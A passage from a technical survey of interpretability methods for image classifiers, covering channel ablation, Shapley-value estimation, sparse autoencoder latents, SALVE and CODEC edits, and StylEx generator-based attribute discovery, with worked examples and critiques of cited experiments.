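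where A stands for the layer's activations, ⊗ for the multiplication by the mask, and F for the remaining layers, which end in the target logit. The penalty R_a sorts the mask's values and measures their squared distance from a list of zeros followed by a ones, so a large λ forces nearly every channel to be fully on or fully off. The method repeats this for different values of a and reports the smallest one at which the logit is at least as high as on the unaltered picture.

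Fong and colleagues tried this on a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels. In their illustration, 25 channels were enough to preserve the logit. They used 21 set sizes with 300 optimisation steps each, so a full sweep takes 6,300 steps per image, whereas ablating the channels one at a time takes 528 runs.

The 25 channels are sufficient but may not be necessary, since another set might work as well. The mask can also keep the logit high by deleting channels that had been lowering it. Zeroing about 500 of the 528 channels also produces activations very different from those in training. Fong and colleagues require smooth masks when they mask pixels, because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that exploit the network's quirks. Channels have no natural neighbours, so the channel version lacks this safeguard.

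### Redundant channels

Ablating one channel at a time badly underestimates importance when two channels do the same job. Suppose a logit equals 4 times max(a, b), where a and b are the activations of two channels and both equal 1. Zeroing either one changes nothing because the other still supplies the maximum, but zeroing both lowers the logit by 4. A ranking based on single ablations would put both channels at the bottom, even though the logit depends only on them.

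The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, handles this case. Start with every channel ablated and restore them one by one. If a comes back first, it adds 4 and b then adds nothing. In the other order, b gets the 4. Averaging over the two orders gives each channel 2. For n channels, the general formula is

φ_k = (1/n) Σ_S [ V(S ∪ {k}) − V(S) ] / C(n−1, |S|)

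where S runs over every set of channels that excludes k, V(S) is the signal when only the channels in S are intact, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. The values always add up to the effect of ablating everything.

| Logit | a, b | Effect of ablating a | Effect of ablating b | Effect of ablating both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 max(a, b) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2, 2 |
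| 4 max(a, b) | 1, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 2.2, 1.8 |
| 2a + 2b | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2 |
| 4 min(a, b) | 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2, 2 |

The second row shows that the problem doesn't require an exact tie. Conductance would not solve it either. If both activations grow in proportion as the picture fades in, a is larger throughout and receives the whole 4. A search for the smallest sufficient set would also keep one channel and discard the other.

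Shapley values also fail to distinguish some cases. Both channels have a value of 2 in three of the four rows, though they are interchangeable in the first, independent in the third and each indispensable in the last. The experimenter has to look at the single and joint ablations as well to tell these cases apart.

Real networks show some evidence of redundancy. Meyes and colleagues found that removing two channels together from their digit classifier reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate removals. They interpret this as a sign of redundant representations, which may be right, but accuracy can behave this way without redundancy. If a picture has a margin of 3 and two independent channels each add 2 to it, removing either one leaves a margin of 1 and the same label, while removing both lowers the margin to -1 and changes the label. Measuring the margin would distinguish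 the two explanations. A related complication is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing channel.

### Estimating Shapley values in a large network

The formula needs V for every possible set of channels, and the number of sets doubles with each extra channel. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling:

1. Put all the channels in a random order.
2. Ablate them one after another, measuring V each time. The fall in V when a channel goes is one sample of its contribution.
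3. Once V drops below a floor, stop measuring and count the remaining contributions as zero.
4. Repeat with new orders, keeping an average and a confidence interval for each channel.
5. Concentrate on channels that might or might not belong in the top 100, and stop when the intervals settle the question.

They compared this with plain sampling on SqueezeNet, a small network with 2,976 channels that they had trained to classify faces by gender. Plain sampling took around 100,000 samples per channel, while their method took fewer than 10,000 for most channels. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. Stopping at the floor reduced the sampling by roughly another factor of ten. The method still takes a lot of computation. Taking 10,000 samples for every channel would mean computing about 30 million contributions, compared with 2,976 ablations if each channel were removed once on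 its own, and each value of V is itself an average over a batch of pictures.

On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 channels before its logits, removing the ten channels with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random channels made no difference. Zhou and colleagues saw only small overall effects, but Ghorbani and Zou removed several channels together and searched the whole network. Many of their top channels were in early layers, where a channel for colour or simple texture serves every class.

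Removing the top 30 channels by Shapley value did as much damage as removing the top 60 by conductance. For the "carousel" class, removing the top ten left accuracy at 20% with the Shapley ranking and 64% with conductance. Ranking by single ablations also did worse than Shapley values on the classes tested. These comparisons somewhat favour the Shapley ranking, because both it and the test are based on removing multiple channels.

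V can be any measure of performance, including the average margin. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou used the face classifier's accuracy on a set balanced by gender and race as V, then ablated the channels with the most negative values. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

The off-distribution objection is harder to answer for Shapley values than for a single ablation. Mean ablation preserves each channel's average, but a Shapley value also depends on how the network behaves with hundreds or thousands of channels ablated. It is debatable whether a channel's contribution to such a damaged network should count towards its importance in the intact classifier. For a few suspected duplicates, ablating them individually and together seems a better use of computing time.

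### Ranking channels by a region of the picture

In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) removes channels in an order based on what they depict. Shu turns each channel in the network's last stage back into an image by running the network's derivatives in reverse, with small trained corrections to brightness and contrast. These images mostly show the whole scene, but they differ in how strongly they show each part.

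Shu took one photograph of a Birman cat, outlined its tail by hand, and scored each channel by the share of its image's energy (the sum of squared pixel values) inside the outline. He used the same resulting ranking for every Birman picture in the test set. For each picture, he averaged each channel's map, set a growing fraction of the averages to zero, reran the final classifying layer, and recorded the probability of "Birman". He removed channels from the highest score to the lowest, from the lowest to the highest, and in 50 random orders.

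| Channels removed | Highest tail score first | Random order | Lowest tail score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The order in which channels are removed clearly matters, and a ranking from one photograph carries over to others of the same breed. The classifier still gives an average probability of 0.83 after losing 70% of its final channels at random. Because probabilities flatten near 1, the gaps in probability with 40% of channels removed probably understate the differences in margin.

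Shu zeroes the channels just before the classifying layer, which makes the effects easy to interpret. If that layer is linear, removing a channel subtracts its average times its weight for each logit from that logit, regardless of which other channels are removed. Unusual combinations of activations then can't disrupt later nonlinear layers, because there are none, and redundancy of the max(a, b) kind can't arise in the logits. It can still exist earlier in the network, which this experiment doesn't test.

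In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Shu discarded 90% of the final channels of ConvNeXt-Base, another image classifier, and trained a new linear layer on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 88.23% to 87.50%. Retraining shows how well the network could do without those channels, whereas ablation shows what the existing classifier relies on. Meyes and colleagues likewise found that a damaged VGG-19 usually recovered most of its accuracy after a single round of retraining.

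Shu describes the Birman experiment as causal localisation of a concept. The intervention shows that the high-scoring channels matter more to the "Birman" probability, but it is weaker evidence that they matter because of the tail. They might instead matter because they have larger activations or larger weights for the class, which a random order does not control for. Repeating the experiment with a ranking based on the cat's face, or on a patch of background, would help settle this.

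## Perturbing learned directions inside the classifier

Ablating a channel removes every pattern it carries, and it may carry more than one. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron in a vision-language model that is strongly active on circles, squares, and pink and red regions. If zeroing such a neuron lowered a classifier's confidence, the experimenter would not know which of these patterns caused the drop. Perturbing a direction instead of a channel can separate the patterns, if the experimenter can find the right direction.

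### Why one channel holds several patterns

The usual explanation is that a network has more patterns to represent than it has channels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks represent the extra patterns with overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this can work if each pattern is rare, because overlapping patterns then seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can suppress the small interference that remains.

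But a layer can have mixed channels without being overcrowded. Suppose two channels represent only two patterns, sails along the direction (1, 1) and wheels along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, but the first channel responds to both patterns. A picture with sails at strength 3 and wheels at strength 1 gives activations of (4, 2). Zeroing the first channel leaves (0, 2), which corresponds to sails at strength 1 and wheels at −1, so it changes both patterns without removing either. Subtracting 3 × (1, 1) instead removes the sails and leaves (1, −1), which is wheels at their original strength.

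An experimenter with labelled examples of sails can fit a direction to them, called a concept activation vector. A sparse autoencoder learns many candidate directions at once without labels.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Sharma's autoencoder for the aircraft classifier is a typical one. It takes the 768 activations x at one position of the map and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

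The first line is the encoder. It produces 8,192 numbers, called latents, most of which should be zero on any given input. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one direction per latent, so x̂ = b_dec + Σ z_k d_k, where d_k is column k of W_dec. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

mean squared error between x̂ and x + 0.01 × mean of |z|

The first term penalises lost information. The second penalises active latents, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each position with few directions. Sharma subtracted the average training activation beforehand, so the directions describe departures from that average. On test pictures, the reconstruction captured 99.78% of the variance.

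This loss does not include the classifier's output. As Shi and colleagues point out, squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ from how much the direction affects behaviour. They describe a language-model experiment in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents near one high-variance direction. Resample ablation of that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first word-piece. An autoencoder trained partly to preserve the output used only two latents near that direction.

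### One ablation, step by step

To ablate latent k on one picture, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the classifier up to the chosen layer and record x.
2. Encode x to get the latents z.
3. Set z_k to zero.
4. Decode, which gives x̂ − z_k d_k.
5. Run the remaining layers on the result and read the confidence signal s.

The effect of the latent is then

s(x̂) − s(x̂ − z_k d_k)

The baseline is x̂, the reconstruction with nothing removed, because encoding and decoding change the activations. If reconstruction alone lowers the margin by 0.5 and reconstruction without the latent lowers it by 0.6, removing the latent accounts for 0.1.

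This correction can be large. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an autoencoder on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. Replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%, with no latents removed. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, report losses of 17 to 26 percentage points for a smaller CLIP model on Tiny-ImageNet, depending on the version of the reconstruction. With losses that large, even the corrected effect is measured on a classifier that performs much worse than the original.

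An experimenter can avoid most of this by subtracting z_k d_k from the original x, which keeps the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The two methods have the same effect on a logit if everything after the layer is linear.

### SALVE: weakening a class through its dominant latent

Flovik's SALVE gives the most dramatic results for a single learned direction. He fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes such as churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. He then trained an autoencoder on the input to the final classifying layer, a vector of 512 numbers in ResNet-18 and 768 in the transformer. The autoencoder has no ReLU, so its latents can be negative. For each class, he picked the latent whose average over the class was furthest from zero.

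He did not set that latent to zero. He edited the weights of the final layer:

w′_ij = w_ij × max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

Here w_ij is the weight from activation j to class i, c_j is entry j of the latent's decoder direction, and α is the strength of the edit. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature instead.

The factor for activation j is the same for every class, so the edit is equivalent to multiplying that activation by the factor. This makes it a graded form of channel ablation, in which the learned direction determines how much each channel is reduced. The edit also weakens any other latents those channels carry, and the factors don't depend on how active the chosen latent is in a particular picture.

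Suppressing the "church" latent in this way reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero in both networks, with little effect on the other nine classes. The classification of a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball changed from "church" to "golf ball" when Flovik either suppressed the church latent or strengthened the golf-ball latent. He had similar success suppressing the other classes.

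One latent was active on both church towers and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, perhaps because churches have other recognisable parts, such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, so the latent seems to count against that class. Activation alone would not have revealed these differences.

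Flovik also retrained the autoencoder ten times from different random starts. The learned directions differed, but the curves of accuracy against α were nearly identical. Changing the batch size used to fine-tune the classifier had a larger effect. With batches of 8 to 16 pictures, moderate values of α suppressed every class, whereas with batches of 64 to 128, only some classes could lose all their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, more latents responded to several classes (one responded to babies, boys and girls), and strong edits did more damage to unrelated classes.

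His baselines were two other editing methods, both of which also reduced the target class to near zero, so SALVE is competitive as a way to disable a class. But a claim about the feature also requires measuring how much damage the same weight edit would do along a random direction, which these baselines don't test.

### The critical suppression strength

The amount of weakening that brings a class's logit to zero, which Flovik compared with the amount that changes its label, follows from the weights and activations. For one picture with activations x_j and one class with weights w_j, the edited logit without its bias term is

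z′(α) = Σ w_j x_j max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

(In this formula z is a logit, not a latent.) The critical suppression strength α_crit is the smallest α at which z′(α) = 0. While α is small enough that no factor reaches zero, the maximum has no effect and the formula simplifies to

z′(α) = z − αR, where z = Σ w_j x_j and R = Σ |c_j| w_j x_j

Setting this to zero gives the estimate α_crit ≈ z/R. A low value means a weak edit is enough to remove the evidence for the class.

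If the weights are (2, 1), the activations are (3, 2) and the feature contributions are c = (0.5, 0.1), the two activations add 6 and 2 to the logit, so z = 8. R is 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2, and the estimate is 8/3.2 = 2.5.

The exact answer is 10. At α = 2 the first factor reaches zero and stays there, because the edit can't make a weight negative. After that, the logit is 2 × (1 − 0.1α), which reaches zero only at α = 10.

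| α | First term | Second term | Exact logit | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −24 |

The linear formula reaches zero too early because its first term becomes negative and cancels part of the second. This is why Flovik describes z/R as a lower bound. But the argument requires the clipped terms to be positive. With weights (−1, 4), activations (1, 2) and c = (1, 0.5), the terms are −1 and 8, so z = 7, R = 3 and the estimate is 2.33. The exact value is 2. The estimate is too high because the negative term becomes positive in the linear formula and raises the logit. Some of a class's weights are normally negative, so z/R isn't guaranteed to be too low, though it usually is.

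The estimate was close to the exact value in ResNet-18, where most factors were still above zero at the critical strength, but far too low in the transformer, where many had already reached zero.

Flovik therefore also solves the exact equation numerically, but his procedure keeps only pictures whose logit goes from positive to negative. It would discard the first example above, because the logit there reaches zero and stays at zero. The reported values describe only pictures on which some evidence against the class remains after the evidence for it is gone.

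The scale of α is also somewhat arbitrary. Doubling a decoder direction and halving its latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves α_crit, and Flovik's autoencoder doesn't fix the length of its directions. Two classes could therefore have different critical strengths because their decoder directions differ in length. The agreement across ten random starts suggests that training produces similar lengths each time, but the lengths could still differ between classes. Dividing each direction by its length first would make the comparison fairer.

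### The aircraft study: large effects from regions, small ones from latents

Sharma zeroed latents in the ordinary way and found much smaller effects. He chose eight latents by hand because they looked interpretable and covered different parts of an aircraft, including landing gear, cabin windows, cockpits and biplane struts. He tested each on the 50 test patches that activated it most, either suppressing the latent or blurring the matching part of the photograph. The table gives averages over the eight latents, with suppression effects measured relative to the unablated reconstruction.

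| Intervention | Drop in true-class logit | Drop in margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the latent at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the latent at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Suppress a random latent at all 49 positions | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Blur the matching patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
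| Blur the 3-by-3 region around the patch | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3-by-3 region | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |

Blurring a 3-by-3 region reduced the margin about 43 times as much as suppressing the latent everywhere. The sizes of the two effects didn't correspond across latents either. Blurring around the flap track fairings (the pods under a wing that house the flap mechanism) changed 54% of predictions, the most of any latent, but suppressing that latent lowered the logit by only 0.012, the least of any. The biplane-strut latent had the third-largest effect when suppressed, but the smallest effect on the logit when its region was blurred.

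Both random controls are weaker than they look. If the autoencoder is as sparse as intended, a randomly chosen latent is usually inactive, and setting it to zero changes nothing. A random latent that was as active on the picture as the selected one would be a stricter comparison. A random region may contain sky or runway, so some of the difference between 4.503 and 1.074 may only show that the classifier relies on the aircraft.

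Blurring is also a broader test than suppression, because it destroys all the evidence in up to 9 of the 49 positions, whichever latents would have represented it, while suppression removes only one latent's share. A latent may also be active in one place because of evidence in another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced latents in a CLIP transformer back to the pixels that drove them. One latent, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor but was driven by a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. In one late layer, about 14 of the first 100 latents showed this mismatch.

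That network uses attention to mix information across the whole picture. Sharma's is convolutional, but his results are similar. Blurring the single patch where a latent was strongest lowered its activation by 0.31 on average, and blurring the surrounding region as well lowered it by 1.58, so most of what drove the latent lay outside its own patch.

The latents also seem less localised than their labels imply. Suppressing a latent everywhere had about 14 times the effect of suppressing it at its strongest position. If the later layers only averaged the positions and applied a linear map, the effect would be proportional to the activation removed, so the latent would have to be active at roughly 14 or more of the 49 positions. A latent labelled "landing gear" that is active across more than a quarter of the map probably represents something broader.

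This was a small study of one classifier, one layer and one autoencoder. It tested only eight hand-picked latents out of 8,192, so it can't show what the most influential latent would do. Searching all the latents for the largest drop in margin would have been a better test of whether any single one is decisive.

### Removing latents in groups

Lim and colleagues removed groups of latents. Their autoencoder had 49,152 latents and used activations from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. For each ImageNet class, they listed the latents most often active on its training images, then switched off the ones at the top of the list and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply as they removed more of these latents, reaching 0.1% when they removed all 49,152.

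In one control, removing random latents had little effect until many were removed, which may again be because most were inactive. The other control removed latents that were often active across every class. This also had little effect, so activity by itself doesn't explain the damage. The result fits Sharma's suggestion that evidence for a class is spread over several latents, though it comes from a different network, and accuracy was measured instead of confidence.

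### Choosing features by what they add to the output

Chatzoudis and colleagues describe a gap between features that matter for reconstruction and features that matter for the task. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, amplifying every active latent raised CLIP's accuracy by up to 4.12 percentage points, while amplifying latents selected using similar pictures and their true labels raised it by up to 21.44 points. But using the same labelled pictures without an autoencoder raised accuracy by 20.16 points, so most of that gain probably came from the labels.

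Melander and colleagues address the gap with CODEC, the method behind their channel deletions in ResNet-50. CODEC applies the autoencoder to the channels' contributions instead of their activations. A channel's contribution is essentially its conductance, approximated in ten steps and summed over the positions of its map. They computed contributions for 50,000 ImageNet pictures, and the autoencoder rewrites each picture's list of positive contributions as a combination of a few "modes". Each mode is a list of channel weights that describes which channels tend to contribute to the output together.

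For each class, they choose the mode whose strength best tracks whether a picture belongs to the class, and they delete the channels with the highest weights in it. The mode only determines which channels to delete, as the latent's direction does in SALVE, and the mode itself is never set to zero.

To measure specificity, they plot the remaining accuracy against the share of channels deleted, for both the target class and another class chosen at random. The score is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the other class's curve. It is zero if accuracy falls equally for both classes, and close to one if accuracy collapses immediately for the target class but holds for the other.

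In ResNet-50, modes built from contributions needed fewer deletions than modes built from activations and did more specific damage. Deleting 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the "black widow" class, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely intact. When only the selected channels were kept, the network could recognise little except the target class. Specificity rose sharply between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks and was generally higher in later ones. It changed little when the researchers varied the autoencoder's size, sparsity or random start.

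In the vision transformer ViT-B, deleting entries of the main activation vectors passed between layers produced the clearest class-specific effects. Deleting entries inside a single MLP layer could have much less effect, because removing such a layer entirely reduced performance by only about 10%. In the deeper half of the network, deleting the entries selected by activation modes hurt unrelated classes more than the target. Melander and colleagues suggest that some strongly active entries were suppressing the target class, which would explain why selecting entries by activation worked so poorly. Each trial used only ten pictures per class, so the individual scores are noisy.

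These experiments are good evidence for selecting channels by contribution. It is less clear what the autoencoder adds, because the ablations compare two kinds of mode with each other but don't compare either with a simple ranking of channels by their average contribution to the class.

### Why the outcomes differ

Flovik disabled whole classes by perturbing single latents, while Sharma changed no predictions. Depth in the network can't explain much of this gap, because both worked close to the final classifying layer. Flovik used the vector after the positions had been averaged and Sharma used the map just before averaging, but suppressing a latent at all 49 positions largely removes that difference.

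The choice of latent probably matters more. Flovik picked the strongest latent for each of ten very different classes, and in a small autoencoder one latent can represent most of what distinguishes a class. Sharma picked latents that resembled aircraft parts, from a set of 8,192, in a task where many of the 70 families look alike. But a latent specific to one class isn't necessarily decisive. Three of Sharma's eight latents had all 50 of their top patches in a single aircraft family. These three included the two with the largest effects, but even the largest effect lowered the margin by only 0.35.

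The edits also work differently. Zeroing a latent removes exactly that latent's contribution, whereas SALVE's α can keep rising until the class fails. By then the edit has weakened or silenced entire channels, along with everything else they carried. Some of SALVE's success may therefore be due to the edit rather than the latent. Flovik could check this by zeroing the "church" latent in his own autoencoder and measuring the margin against the unablated reconstruction.

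The remaining explanation is that evidence is distributed, and a large autoencoder can make it look more distributed. Shi and colleagues list splitting, in which several latents share what the network treats as one feature, among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Zeroing one of these latents leaves the others in place, much as zeroing one of two duplicate channels leaves the other. If effects on the margin added up, it would take about 43 latents like Sharma's to match the effect of blurring one region. That seems a plausible number for an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, so a ranking of single latents can badly understate how much the classifier depends on what they represent together.

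## Finding influential image attributes with an image generator: StylEx

Ablating a channel or a learned direction shows how much a classifier depends on it, but the experimenter still has to work out what it represents. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which instead edits a channel of an image generator, so a person can see what changed. This is only useful if single channels control recognisable attributes, as they often do in a family of generators called StyleGAN.

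### From random code to picture

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network. Its generator learns to draw pictures that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real photographs. Older generators of this kind feed a list of random numbers into their first layer. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, designed StyleGAN to work differently:

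1. Draw a random code z of 512 numbers.
2. Pass z through a small network that turns it into another list of 512 numbers, w.
3. For each layer of the generator, apply a learned linear map to w and add a constant. The results are the layer's styles, which set the strength of its feature maps.
4. Start from a fixed 4-by-4 array and let the layers build the picture up to full resolution.

Converting the random code to w first helps to separate attributes. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, no random code should produce one, so the space of codes has to be warped to exclude that combination. w doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so hair length and masculinity can vary along straighter, more separate lines. The styles at different layers also control features at different scales. Copying the coarsest layers' styles from one face to another transfers pose, face shape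 and glasses, while copying the finest layers' styles mainly transfers colours.

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, the second version of StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. StyleGAN2 has one style number per feature map, and raising that number increases the map's influence on the next layer. The numbers from all the layers together form the style vector, and the space of these vectors is called StyleSpace.

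Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, measured how well StyleSpace separates attributes. They generated 500,000 faces and used 40 classifiers to label them for attributes such as smiling and lipstick. They scored each latent space for disentanglement, which is 1 if every channel captures at most one attribute. The random codes z scored 0.31, w 0.54 and StyleSpace 0.75.

Their face generator had 6,048 style channels that control feature maps, and 1,871 of these (31%) acted consistently on one region, such as the hair or mouth. The share was 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms, so faces may be an unusually favourable case. Single channels controlled 16 of the 26 facial attributes they examined, including grey hair. They found no such channel for "young" or "chubby", which are probably combinations of several visible changes.

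### Training the generator with the classifier in the loop

An ordinary StyleGAN2 generates random images instead of reproducing a given photograph, and it may leave out small details that the classifier relies on.

StylEx addresses the first problem with an encoder E, a network that turns a photograph x into a code w. It then appends the classifier's output C(x) to the code, computes the styles from the combined list, and generates a reconstruction x′. The encoder, generator and discriminator train together while the classifier stays fixed. The training loss has four parts:

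Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is the usual adversarial loss, which pushes the generator towards realistic pictures.
- L_reg is a smoothness penalty from StyleGAN2. It encourages a step of a given size in w to change the picture by about the same amount wherever the step starts. Karras and colleagues found that this also makes it easier to find a code that reproduces a given photograph.
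- L_rec is ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁. The first term compares pixels. The second compares the pictures' activations in a separate vision network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixels do. The third checks that the encoder gives both pictures nearly the same code.
- L_cls is the KL divergence D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)], which is zero when the classifier gives both pictures the same probabilities. If it gives the original leaf a 0.9 probability of being sick and the reconstruction only 0.5, the penalty is 0.51.

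The last term, L_cls, matters most when the classifier's evidence covers only a small part of the image. Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, give the example of hard exudates, a well-known marker of diabetic macular oedema (DME) in retinal photographs. A reconstruction without them could still closely match the original in most pixels, but a DME classifier's output would change, so L_cls would penalise it.

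L_cls doesn't require the evidence to be visible, though. In principle, the generator could satisfy it with a faint pattern that affects the classifier but means nothing to a person. The adversarial loss discourages unnatural patterns, but people still have to look at the edited pictures to check.

### AttFind: searching for a covering set

After training, AttFind searches the style vector for channels that move the classifier towards a chosen class y. It starts with images that the classifier assigns to another class. A positive effect means that changing the channel raised y's logit.

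1. For every picture, push each channel up and then down, one channel at a time, and record the change in y's logit.
2. Average the changes over the pictures, separately for each channel and direction.
3. Discard a channel if both directions raise y's logit on average.
4. Select the channel and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove every picture on which this change raised the logit by more than a threshold t. AttFind treats these pictures as explained.
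6. Repeat with the remaining pictures and channels until no pictures are left or the list contains M channels.

Suppose t = 1 and there are three pictures and three channels, each already pushed in its better direction.

| Channel | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Average in round 1 | Average in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.30 | already chosen |
| B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.2 |
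| C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 1.5 |

AttFind selects A first. A's effect exceeds 1 on pictures 1 and 2, so AttFind removes both from the set. Only picture 3 remains, where C has an effect of 1.5 and B only 0.2, so AttFind selects C and stops. B is not in the output, although it has the second-highest average and exceeds the threshold on two of the three pictures.

The output is therefore a covering set, a short list of channels that together account for as many pictures as possible. This helps avoid listing several channels that do the same thing, but a channel missing from the list may still be influential. The averages from the first round are better suited to ranking the channels.

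The threshold can also change which channels AttFind picks. With t = 1.9, choosing A removes only picture 1. Over the other two pictures, B averages 0.8 and C averages 0.75, so AttFind picks B second.

Step 3 discards a channel if raising and lowering it both push the classifier towards "dog", because the edits may only be making the cat look unnatural. But this rule would also discard a genuine feature whose middle values most favour "cat". For example, if a classifier associates cats with medium-sized pupils, both larger and smaller pupils could raise the "dog" logit.

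With more than two classes, the margin would be a safer signal than y's logit, for the reasons given earlier.

StylEx has two strategies for explaining a single picture. Independent selection lists the channels that individually have the largest effects on the classifier's output for that picture. Subset selection changes one channel at a time, choosing the most influential remaining channel given the changes already made, and stops when the label flips. In one example, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect on the probability but together changed the label from "sick" to "healthy".

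### Flip rates and the user study

*Explaining in Style* used 1,000 randomly chosen pictures to test how often changing up to ten of the selected channels flipped the classifier's answer. The classifiers were all at least 95% accurate on their test sets. In one comparison, AttFind was kept but the generator was trained without the classifier. The other comparison also replaced AttFind with Wu and colleagues' method, which selects the channels whose values differ most between the classes without testing how the classifier responds when they change.

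| Classifier | AttFind, generator trained with the classifier | AttFind, ordinary generator | Wu and colleagues' selection, ordinary generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas with or without DME | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

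On faces, nearly all the improvement comes from measuring the effect of each change instead of looking for differences between classes. The same gap between correlation and intervention appears inside classifiers. Training the generator with the classifier adds almost nothing on faces, presumably because an ordinary face generator already draws glasses and grey hair well.

When the generator was trained without the classifier, the classifier classified every generated retina as healthy, so no edit could produce a diseased one. The 0% therefore reflects a limit of the generator and doesn't show that the classifier ignores the attributes in question. The figure for cats and dogs is low because the two animals differ in so many ways that ten changes usually aren't enough. Forty changes flipped the classification of 94% of the pictures.

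The classifier may rely on more than ten attributes even if changing ten produces a high flip rate. The generator receives the classifier's output during training, which encourages it to develop channels that can change that output. Larger steps also flip more labels. Changing ten random channels by the same amounts would show how much of the flipping depends on which channels are selected.

The user study tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two others showed the same attribute, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

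| Classifier | StylEx | Wu and colleagues' selection |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% |

Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the top attribute of the age classifier, everyone used the word "glasses". The descriptions shared a word for all but one of the StylEx channels in this part, compared with fewer than half of the channels from the other method. These results show that the changes are recognisable and distinct, but a channel that altered two things together could still pass both tests.

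### Two attempts at reproduction

The original training code wasn't available, so van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt StylEx in another software framework and loaded the published weights. They recovered the same four top attributes for perceived age: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. Their user study of 30 people gave 94% for gender and 97.8% for age, close to the original results. When they tried to train the system themselves on small images of handwritten digits, training was unstable and sometimes failed. Their work supports the search procedure but doesn't test the benefit of training with the classifier.

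A second team, in a report also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained new models on three datasets at lower resolution. They also found that the attributes were distinct and could flip predictions, and their 54 participants could identify the attributes "to a certain degree". Image quality fell as they changed more attributes at once, so some flips that need many edits may come partly from unnatural images. However, these models' poorer quality makes a direct comparison with the original difficult.

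### Medical images and the expert panel

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks using chest X-rays and photographs of the outer eye or retina. Instead of using AttFind's covering search, they pushed each channel up and down by four standard deviations and recorded the share of pictures on which the classifier's probability changed by more than 0.15. In the example, channels A and B would tie on a count like this with a threshold of 1 on the logit.

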